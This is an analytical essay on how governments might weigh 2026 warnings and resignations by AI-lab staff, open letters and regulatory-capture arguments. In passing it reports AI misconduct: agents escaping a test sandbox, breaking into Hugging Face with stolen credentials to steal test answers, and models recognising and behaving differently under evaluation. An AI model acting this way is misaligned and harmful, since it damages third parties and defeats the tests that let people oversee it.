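This admission is useful evidence in Anthropic's favour, because a critic who wanted to damage the company would have had reason to describe a skipped test if he had seen one. It is not strong evidence, though, because he had worked there for only four months, on pretraining, and might not have known about a compromise elsewhere in the company.

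The resignation therefore gave officials little reason to doubt Anthropic's past factual claims, but somewhat more reason to doubt its promises, since Coxon had worked at two of the leading labs and thought competition would eventually override good intentions. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed Coxon, said in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that Coxon "wasn't knocking Anthropic." Coxon had moved there because of its reputation for safety, and concluded within months that no company could do this work safely.

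The strongest evidence was about motives. In the same interview, Ramkumar called Coxon's exit a counterargument to David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, because after leaving the company Coxon would not necessarily gain from regulation.

The strength of the counterargument depends on what Coxon gave up. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs. Coxon said he left two months before his first shares would have vested and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If he had wanted only money, he could have waited until November and posted the same warning, so leaving early is good evidence that he meant it.

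Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, however, so Ramkumar wasn't quite right to say that he "no longer has skin in the game". Coxon could profit from his warning if frightening claims about AI make investors think the technology is more powerful. That seems unlikely to have been his plan, since he called OpenAI irresponsible and wanted governments to slow it down, both of which could easily reduce the value of his shares. But an official who wanted to know about his financial interests would need to ask about both companies.

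As with Hubinger's estimate, Coxon's forecast deserved less weight than his account of what his colleagues believed. VandeHei and Allen wrote that such "vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise", but also argued that ignoring people who had seen unreleased models would be reckless.

One of Coxon's less dramatic statements was easier to check. He told Axios that models now know when they are being tested, and think about it. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a lab can honestly report a good result that doesn't show how the model will behave in use. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute could look for this themselves when they test a model. An official deciding how far to rely on the labs' safety reports would learn more by following up this remark than by asking Coxon how likely extinction is.

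### Whether Coxon was independent

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon feared AI before he joined a lab, and that he belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and has funded much of the work on AI risk. Many people had first heard that Coxon was a programmer who became alarmed by his own work. Goertzel is an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build general AI and strongly disagrees with the people who want to stop it.

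Goertzel writes that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in technology and politics, which had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. He says Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, one of the movement's main funders, but concedes that the exact amount is hard to confirm because the public records no longer seem to show individual recipients. He also notes that Coxon told TIME he hoped to do work like that of Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios for the future of AI.

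If this history is accurate, a public resignation is weaker evidence that a lab is careless, because people who already feared AI might resign with a warning whatever they saw inside. Suppose such a person had a 5% chance of doing so after seeing careless work and a 4% chance after seeing careful work. The likelihood ratio would be 1.25, so the resignation should raise an official's estimate of the chance that the lab is careless from 20% to only about 24%.

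But Coxon's belief isn't insincere just because he held it earlier, and Goertzel himself thinks that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". The earlier belief also doesn't explain why Hubinger, Marks and Benton agreed with what Coxon said about his colleagues. They might share his outlook, and Hubinger's estimate of the danger could be wrong for the same reasons as Coxon's. But they were still reporting what people at AI companies believe, which includes any outlook they share.

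The publicity also raised a question about independence. On September 24, the media company Pirate Wires claimed on X that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent advocates of AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews. SmokingJoe (2026), a forum user, copied the X post the next day in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Pirate Wires relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said that DEY. had also arranged in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate of stopping the development of superintelligence, to give interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement.

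The Pirate Wires post acknowledged that Coxon had said he was not working with any outside organisation. Both accounts could be true if he said this before hiring the firm. An unknown researcher whose post had reached 100 million people could obviously use help answering calls. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, says Coxon "stumbled into" a powder keg without knowing what would follow. The booking of Soares would be harder to reconcile with that description, because it suggests that somebody at the firm knew about the resignation beforehand.

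Even a planned campaign could contain true statements. But if Coxon had misled people about who was helping him, an official should trust him less on matters that only he could confirm, such as private conversations with unnamed executives. The official would have no new reason to doubt his account of Anthropic's vesting rules, because the company could contradict it.

### Attention in Congress and at the White House

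Members of Congress reacted quickly. On September 9, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity" (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). By September 11, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

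The most significant Republican to respond was probably Ted Cruz, whose Senate committee oversees the Commerce Department and therefore CAISI. Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". On the television programme *The View*, he discussed legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" that he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from lab staff and included legislators who do not often take a forceful part in debates about AI.

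Some of these officials seem to have both believed the labs' warnings and trusted their motives. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, said that everyone wanted regulation, "including the industry". Sanders instead treated the posts as an admission, which is a reason to believe the danger is real but not to trust the companies to manage it.

One senior Democrat may have moved the other way. The ranking member of a House committee (its most senior minority-party member) told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring "extreme predictions" to lawmakers usually undermine their own credibility. This is a useful warning to employees who think the most frightening number will be the most persuasive, because a forecast of extinction will make some members of Congress less interested in whatever the speaker says next.

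The same ranking member supported a select committee on AI because it could learn about the subject and spare other members' staff the work. Officials' support for a proposal is therefore poor evidence that they believe the warning that prompted it, since they may want to appear responsive or to pass the problem to someone else.

House Republican leaders gave no sign that they thought the matter urgent. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a data centre bill. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided whether to create a select committee if his party won the House.

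The White House's public response was inconsistent. On September 14, six days after Coxon resigned, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It would soon require companies to report security incidents. In November Trump said he didn't mind "guardrails" if they did not leave the United States far behind China, and later told foreign leaders that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation".

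The task force suggests that officials did not think the danger was entirely imaginary. Trump could have dismissed extinction and still worried about cyberattacks, since that worry doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence. He could also have wanted to reassure voters before an election. His remarks show that the staff warnings did not produce a settled change of view at the top of the administration, but they are very little evidence of whether he trusted any particular lab.

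### Proposals and laws

Several of the proposals that politicians promoted that week already existed. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was pushing a bipartisan bill that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems. The Cruz bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The article credits Coxon's post with bringing the three senators together. But Thune's comments to Reuters in July show that work on the bill was already well under way, so the resignation may have helped the bill but can't have started it.

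Cruz had earlier tried to stop states from regulating AI and lost a Senate vote by 99 to 1. He may be interested in a federal law because he is newly concerned about the danger, because it could replace the states' rules, or both. His public comments do not make clear which.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill in response to Coxon and introduced it later in September. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would apply to systems already in use. By November, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for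 the next Congress.

New York City moved faster than Congress in at least one respect, by bringing the companies and their critics to the same hearing. Council Speaker Julie Menin invited Coxon to testify at the October 5 hearing, and he confirmed that he would. The council also expected Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo, whose refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers had exposed its gag clause. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The office subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not replied.

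Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its most advanced models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Google and Meta chose policy staff. Council members could ask Graham what the tests had found, while a policy executive might have had to check with a colleague. Members could also ask the company to respond immediately to a former employee's claim, which nobody could do when the claim was a post on X.

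One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers a share of any penalties the city recovered from AI companies. This would encourage people with evidence of a violation to come forward, but Coxon would probably have earned nothing for his warning, because he didn't allege a violation. The reward would also make a report slightly weaker evidence of sincerity, since some people might report in the hope of being paid. Investigators would then have to rely more on documents, which they should do anyway.

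No federal law responding to these warnings appears to have passed by early December 2026. The nearest thing to a new obligation came in October, when the White House demanded that companies report security incidents but stated no penalties. This was a month after Coxon resigned and one day after Anthropic disclosed what its models had done on government websites. The timing suggests that specific incidents prompted the demand more directly than forecasts did.

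### Other explanations for the response

Coxon was not the first person to say these things. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the danger. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg compares the audiences for several resignation posts:

| Speaker | Date | Company | Views of the post |
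|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic | More than 100 million within days |

Leike was more senior than Coxon and knew far more about how his company handled safety. If officials had been responding mainly to the quality of the evidence, his resignation should have had at least as large an effect, so something else must explain much of the difference.

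The obvious candidate is a series of incidents involving AI systems in the meantime. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted similar episodes at Anthropic and Meta when it covered the resignation. When Coxon warned in September about losing control, an official who had read about the July escape already had a concrete example in mind.

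The companies had also been asking for rules. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said days earlier that AI was entering a frightening phase, and on September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. Amodei had long supported government vetting of the most advanced models. Legislators could agree with Coxon more easily when the companies he criticised were asking for some of the same things.

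Lichtenberg describes how public opinion began to turn against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not good, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Governors of both parties who had welcomed the industry were restricting it. Members of Congress facing an election had a reason to criticise AI companies whether or not they believed that AI could cause extinction. Johnson's choice to schedule a bill about data centres suggests that House leaders thought them a more pressing subject than extinction.

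The audience may also have grown because it was already large. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an "availability cascade," in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more people repeat it. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. An official who heard about Coxon from 50 people in a week learned that the story was popular, but gained perhaps one or two pieces of evidence beyond the original post.

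These explanations are hard to separate because they all applied at once. But the incidents alone do not seem to have been enough. More than 1,100 AI company employees had signed an open letter in July, soon after OpenAI's agents escaped, and the response from Congress was smaller. Many of the legislators who spoke in September responded to Coxon or his colleagues by name, so the resignation probably caused them to speak that week. The resignation is much less likely to have caused the policies they proposed, since people were already working on most of them.

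The News International particularly credits Hubinger, arguing that lawmakers found it hard to dismiss confirmation from inside a company known for safety as activism. Ramkumar also thought the confirmation remarkable. This fits the theory of evidence better than the audience figures do, because Hubinger could have stayed silent, his job gave him relevant knowledge, and his statement was awkward for his employer. But Leike and Sharma did not receive similar public support from colleagues, or at least not as prominently, so nobody can tell how much difference such support would have made in a quieter year.

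### David Robinson and the safety reports

By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Officials rely on these reports, which describe how the company tested a model, what it found and why it considered the model safe enough to release. Someone who leads the writing presumably sees early drafts, asks researchers to explain their results, and knows which passages caused arguments. Few people would be better placed to tell a government whether the published version left out something important.

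But "broken" is an opinion about a culture, and people who agree on every fact about OpenAI could still disagree about whether the word was fair. A company with an unhappy, hurried culture can also publish accurate reports, perhaps because somebody like Robinson insists on it. An official who read only the resignation and the reply should be more doubtful about OpenAI's assurance that it slows down when it needs to, but only slightly more doubtful about the test results in any particular report.

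Robinson's job suggests better questions. A committee could ask whether anyone removed a failed test from a draft, whether a model changed after the tests described in the report, and how many days the writers had between receiving the final results and publishing. OpenAI would have drafts and messages that could confirm or contradict the answers. The committee could also test the company's reply by asking for a dated list of launches it had delayed for safety reasons, since a company that slows down when necessary should be able to name a few.

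The resignation might matter more for future reports than for past ones. If Robinson had been resisting pressure to make the reports more flattering, the old ones could be fairly good and the next ones worse. Hirschman worried about this kind of decline, in which the person who left may have been the one maintaining quality. But a successor with better support from management might improve the reports. Officials could check whether the next few reports describe fewer failures than the old ones, give less detail about methods, or leave out tests that earlier reports included.

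### Whether safety staff should leave

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many employees took this advice, it would change both what the labs do and what governments can learn about them.

One argument for leaving is that safety staff help the company by staying. Their work can make a model easier to sell, and their presence can reassure officials who would otherwise be more suspicious. Employees who expect the company to ignore them when it matters may reasonably feel they are giving it a reputation it doesn't deserve. Skilled researchers are also hard to replace, so losing many of them could slow a lab down. Even a credible threat to leave might win concessions that years of internal argument had not.

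Staying can also change people. Writing about officials who stayed in the US government during the Vietnam War, Hirschman described how an administration can tame its dissenters by giving them a recognised role. Everyone expects their objections, listens politely, and carries on. A safety team could end up in the same position, with a regular slot in the launch meeting but no power to delay a launch.

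The argument against resigning is that the labs need careful people inside them. Goertzel describes advice from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation associated with effective altruism, that people who want to influence AI should take jobs at the labs and change them from within. He is suspicious of effective altruism but does not think this advice is stupid. A researcher who stays may fix a dangerous flaw that nobody outside would have found. If the researcher leaves, the lab may hire someone less careful and build the same model.

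Hubinger's reply to Coxon shows how two people can agree about the danger and still make different choices. Stanciuc reads it as coming from someone who finds the argument for continuing good enough and is honest about how badly things might go. Hubinger had stayed at Anthropic and so could also confirm Coxon's account as a current employee. If everyone who shared Coxon's fears had resigned before him, perhaps nobody at the company would have been willing to say publicly that he was right.

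For governments, the largest disadvantage of Bengio's advice may be that silence from a lab's employees becomes weaker evidence that the lab is safe. Imagine a lab where 20 people would know about a serious safety problem. Ten of them are cautious, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The other ten are less concerned, and each has a 2% chance. If they all decide independently, there is about a 91% chance that somebody reports the problem. If the ten cautious people leave beforehand, the chance falls to about 18%.

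An official who began with a 20% suspicion and heard no complaints from the full group could lower it to about 3%. After the cautious people had left, the same silence would lower it only to about 17%. The lab would look calmer from outside, and an official who didn't know who had left might feel reassured by the silence, even though the remaining group was less likely to complain.

This calculation assumes that cautious employees who stay would speak. If a contract, a planned share sale or loyalty to colleagues would keep them quiet, the government loses little when they leave, and it may gain some witnesses who are freer to talk. The departures also give regulators information. If half of a safety team resigns within a few months, a regulator has good reason to ask why, especially if the people who leave have different backgrounds and give the same specific reason.

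Some employees could do more good by moving to a government testing body than by staying or joining a campaign. CAISI and the AI Security Institute need people who understand how labs train models and where a test is likely to miss something. A former lab researcher would know which documents to request and could recognise an evasive answer. That knowledge would go out of date as the labs changed their methods, so the testing bodies would have to keep recruiting and would still need somebody inside the labs willing to talk to them.

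## Open letters and the charge of self-interest

Employees who want to warn the public and keep their jobs can sign a letter together. A company can fire one critic fairly easily, but firing 100 would disrupt its work and attract attention. Because signing is less risky than speaking alone, more people are willing to do it, but each signature is weaker evidence of conviction.

A letter can show an official that a worry extends beyond one unhappy person. If senior people sign, some of the worried staff have probably seen the company's plans and unreleased models. If employees of competing companies sign, the worry is unlikely to come from one company's bad management or marketing.

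Every signatory of an open letter has to accept the text, so organisers tend to remove anything that some of them would dispute, which often includes the specific claims an official could check. Colleagues and managers can see who has signed, so some people may sign to avoid standing out. Others may sign because they trust those who wrote the text, so the signatures aren't fully independent.

Much also depends on whether the signatories are opposing their employer or agreeing with it.

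### Letters against the employer

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders didn't, and had only weak obligations to tell governments. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics through their vested equity.
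- It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth and last principle is the most demanding for a company. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a signatory, distinguished trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety details of no competitive value. The signatories accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process if the company had one. A company could still worry that employees would decide for themselves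 when that process had failed. Under its current policy, OpenAI accepts much of the second principle but not the fourth, since it treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees all signed anonymously. So did two of the seven former employees, although the company had recently said it was releasing former staff from their non-disparagement terms. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to give his name. These numbers are small, but they fit the signatories' complaint that people feared retaliation. Officials also couldn't check what the six anonymous signatories had done at OpenAI. The well-known AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, but they could vouch only for its principles, not for what the anonymous employees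 had seen.

Later that summer, lab employees took sides on California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test whether those models could cause severe harm and to take reasonable care to prevent it. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill could drive companies out of the state. Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo replied in a public letter that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was now opposing it. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill.

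Supporting a particular law against an employer's wishes is better evidence of belief than supporting regulation in general. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, so current employees who supported it risked annoying their managers. Anthropic's staff risked less, because their company had said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, and said this could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also said that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The veto is therefore poor evidence that Newsom disbelieved the employees, since he may have accepted most of what they said about the danger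 but disliked their remedy.

In 2025, former employees tried to hold OpenAI to its promise of nonprofit control. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board controlled the company later formed under it. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure that would end this control. The following April, 12 former employees submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. That month, about ten former employees also joined academics and others in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the change.

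Musk owns a competing AI company, so an official had good reason to be wary of his lawsuit. But the 12 former employees could describe what OpenAI's leaders had told their own staff, which officials would have struggled to learn elsewhere. According to the brief, the company had used nonprofit control to attract recruits, and Altman had stressed its importance at an all-staff meeting in 2020. Other people at the meeting could confirm or deny this. Any of the 12 who still held OpenAI shares might also have gained from a structure that investors preferred, which makes their opposition to it more credible.

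In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. In October the two attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring, with conditions. Under these, the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and directors deciding safety questions must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The conditions show that the two offices wanted more than OpenAI's assurances. It is unclear how much the former employees' letter and brief contributed, because the attorneys general already had legal authority over the nonprofit and were examining the plan before the former employees wrote.

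### Pacing the Frontier

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two models, OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were taking a cybersecurity test when they found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and steal the answers to the test.

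Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Officials therefore didn't have to rely on OpenAI's word that the attack had happened. The delay was also a reason to doubt how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the prototype. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had made the company pause its own model training, and that the agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold at which OpenAI had promised to pause development until it had better controls. By July 29, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode had crossed that threshold.

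A week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They said no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

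The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) is one of several headlines that went further than the text. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed the same text and added the comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". An official can't tell from a signature alone which view a signatory holds.

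The number of signatories grew quickly. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day. A day later, thezvi counted 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and by August 2 Willison (2026) found 1,324. Later signatories could see who had already signed, so the growth is better evidence that the letter was popular than that people reached the same conclusion independently. The total is also hard to interpret because the organisers did not publish how many employees they invited. About 1,300 people could be a large share of the labs' research staff or a small share of all their employees.

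The seniority of the signatories was more unusual. They included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic cofounders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, and that he had discussed with the White House the need to pace development.

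For most of these companies, *Pacing the Frontier* was therefore closer to a joint statement by management and employees than to a staff revolt. The signatories admitted that competition would make it hard for any of their employers to slow down alone, which was awkward for those employers. But they didn't name any company's failures or mention the attack on Hugging Face.

The US government does not appear to have answered the letter directly. The administration was already restricting particular models. Earlier that summer, Anthropic had suspended two of them for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. In September the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This was the closest step to the international effort the signatories wanted, but it may have had more to do with diplomacy already under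 way than with the letter. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but Congress had passed no new law by early December, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

### The capture argument

Critics of the labs often treat calls for regulation as an attempt at regulatory capture. Applied to an open letter, the argument goes roughly like this:

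1. The rules would burden the labs' smaller rivals more than the labs.
2. The signatories own shares in the labs, so they would profit.
3. They would therefore sign whether or not the danger was real.
4. The letter is therefore no evidence of danger.

If the third claim is completely true, the fourth follows, because the letter would be equally likely whether or not the danger was real. The letter would then leave an official's estimate of the danger unchanged, so the argument can't show that the danger is invented. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has accused the labs of seeking capture. He also said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The claim about panic needs separate evidence, for example that the attack on Hugging Face was less serious than it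 looked.

#### Do the rules hurt smaller rivals more?

Regulation could give large AI labs an advantage over smaller competitors, because many of its costs don't depend much on a company's size. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, for example, they would take up 0.1% of revenue at a lab that earns $20 billion but 20% at a startup that earns $100 million.

Legislators can deal with this by exempting small companies. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed federal safety rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to Quartz, the rules would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, so the startup in the example would be exempt. But Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. They might be right if, for instance, large customers came to expect every supplier to meet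 the standards written for the biggest labs.

In October, an Anthropic-written bill began circulating in Congress. Sacks replied that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is fair if the threshold counts only computing operations, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed number that covers a few companies today could cover hundreds in several years. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times as high. If the October bill kept the June proposal's test for revenue and research spending, though, most startups would still be exempt. Congress could settle this drafting question without deciding what anyone at Anthropic wants.

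#### Do the signatories profit?

Many signatories own shares, and Anthropic's have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026. But it is hard to say whether a slowdown would raise the value of those shares. It would delay new products, whose revenue the labs need to pay for computing. It could also protect the companies already ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, September 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. If every lab slowed down equally, the leader would presumably stay in front.

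Karpf thinks the labs' commercial interests are a reason not to let the labs regulate themselves, while Sacks thinks those interests are a reason to reject the rules the labs propose. An official convinced that the labs are self-interested still has to decide whether that calls for more regulation or less.

Some people, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, have risked or given up equity to speak, which contradicts the claim that everyone who warns about AI is protecting an investment. An official can learn much less from their cases about the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, who gave up nothing by signing, and Kokotajlo's sacrifice is not evidence of Amodei's sincerity.

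An official who dismisses lab employees' opinions because they own shares would also have to dismiss those of critics who have invested in AI. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the campaign group the Revolving Door Project, describes one of the labs' critics, Sacks, as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments.

#### Would they say it anyway?

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which applied to the most expensive models. They should have liked the bill if they supported regulation only to burden competitors. Their opposition suggests that regulation is often against their commercial interests, so the employees who supported the bill weren't simply repeating what was good for their employers.

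In a more careful version of the argument, labs support regulation in general but oppose any bill that would bind them. OpenAI's record gives this some support. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and computer scientist, called the company's recent policy proposals vague and said it ultimately wants to stop states from regulating (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). OpenAI replied that it works with both parties and with legislatures across the country. An official who suspects a company of opposing every binding bill should pay little attention to its letters and ask which bills it has supported.

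People whose statements don't depend on the facts are unlikely to change their position when the facts change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He says he changed his view because AI has been speeding up AI development since about the summer of 2026, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued goals that nobody gave them. He worries that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

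This is some evidence against the third claim, because Amodei's advice did follow events. But Anthropic's position had also changed. In 2023 it was a small company trying to catch up, and a slowdown would have hurt it more than it would now. Looking at people whose commercial position didn't change could separate the two explanations. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who has spent three years testing what AI can do, commented under the letter that the recent pace of progress "has been a shock". Rahtz presumably owns Google shares, but also owned them in earlier years, so they don't explain the surprise.

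The third claim is probably true of some signatories, which is a good reason to treat the letter as weaker evidence than 1,300 separate warnings. But the letter would be worthless as evidence only if nearly all of them would have signed no matter what they had seen at work.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed an outline for federal legislation covering companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks when they begin to train it or use it internally, not only when they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do. A lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also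 block a model, even during training, if its safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities.

Sacks called the plan obvious regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, and he argued that the approach would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates usually reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. This reply creates a difficulty for Amodei. Exempting small developers from the law would address Sacks's objection but leave a gap like the one Newsom complained about when he vetoed SB 1047, while covering them would make Sacks's objection about cost much stronger.

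Some parts of the plan are hard to explain as regulatory capture. A company that wanted protection from its critics would probably ask Congress to override state laws and limit lawsuits. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and doesn't think complying with it should shield a company from liability. Anthropic (2026) had taken the same position on liability in June. The power to block training would also fall hardest on the labs with the most capable models, including Anthropic.

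Anthropic had weakened its case in October, however. It was circulating a bill that would have overridden some state laws, which surprised people who knew the company had broadly opposed doing so. A senior Anthropic policy official then backed away from parts of the bill. Anthropic had said that federal law should override state law only if the federal rules were rigorous, so the bill may not have been a reversal, but Curi reports that it still increased distrust in Washington. Administration officials were also angry that Amodei had attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had affected government websites. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic said it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete. These complaints concern Anthropic's candor and consistency, and they could reasonably lead officials to trust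 its policy advice less without changing their view of how dangerous AI is.

According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks had told the labs in September to slow down voluntarily without asking for anything in return, and had said that liability for harmful products, rather than an approval system, should discipline them. This is a fair challenge, because a lab that slowed down alone would be giving up an advantage to show it was sincere. But a lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Suppose two labs each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gains 0 and the other gains 4. In this prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain 2 instead of 3. A sincere lab could therefore ask for a law for the reason Amodei gives,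 that only a legal requirement would make every company comply.

Anthropic has taken some steps unilaterally. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). According to Parekh's earlier article, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

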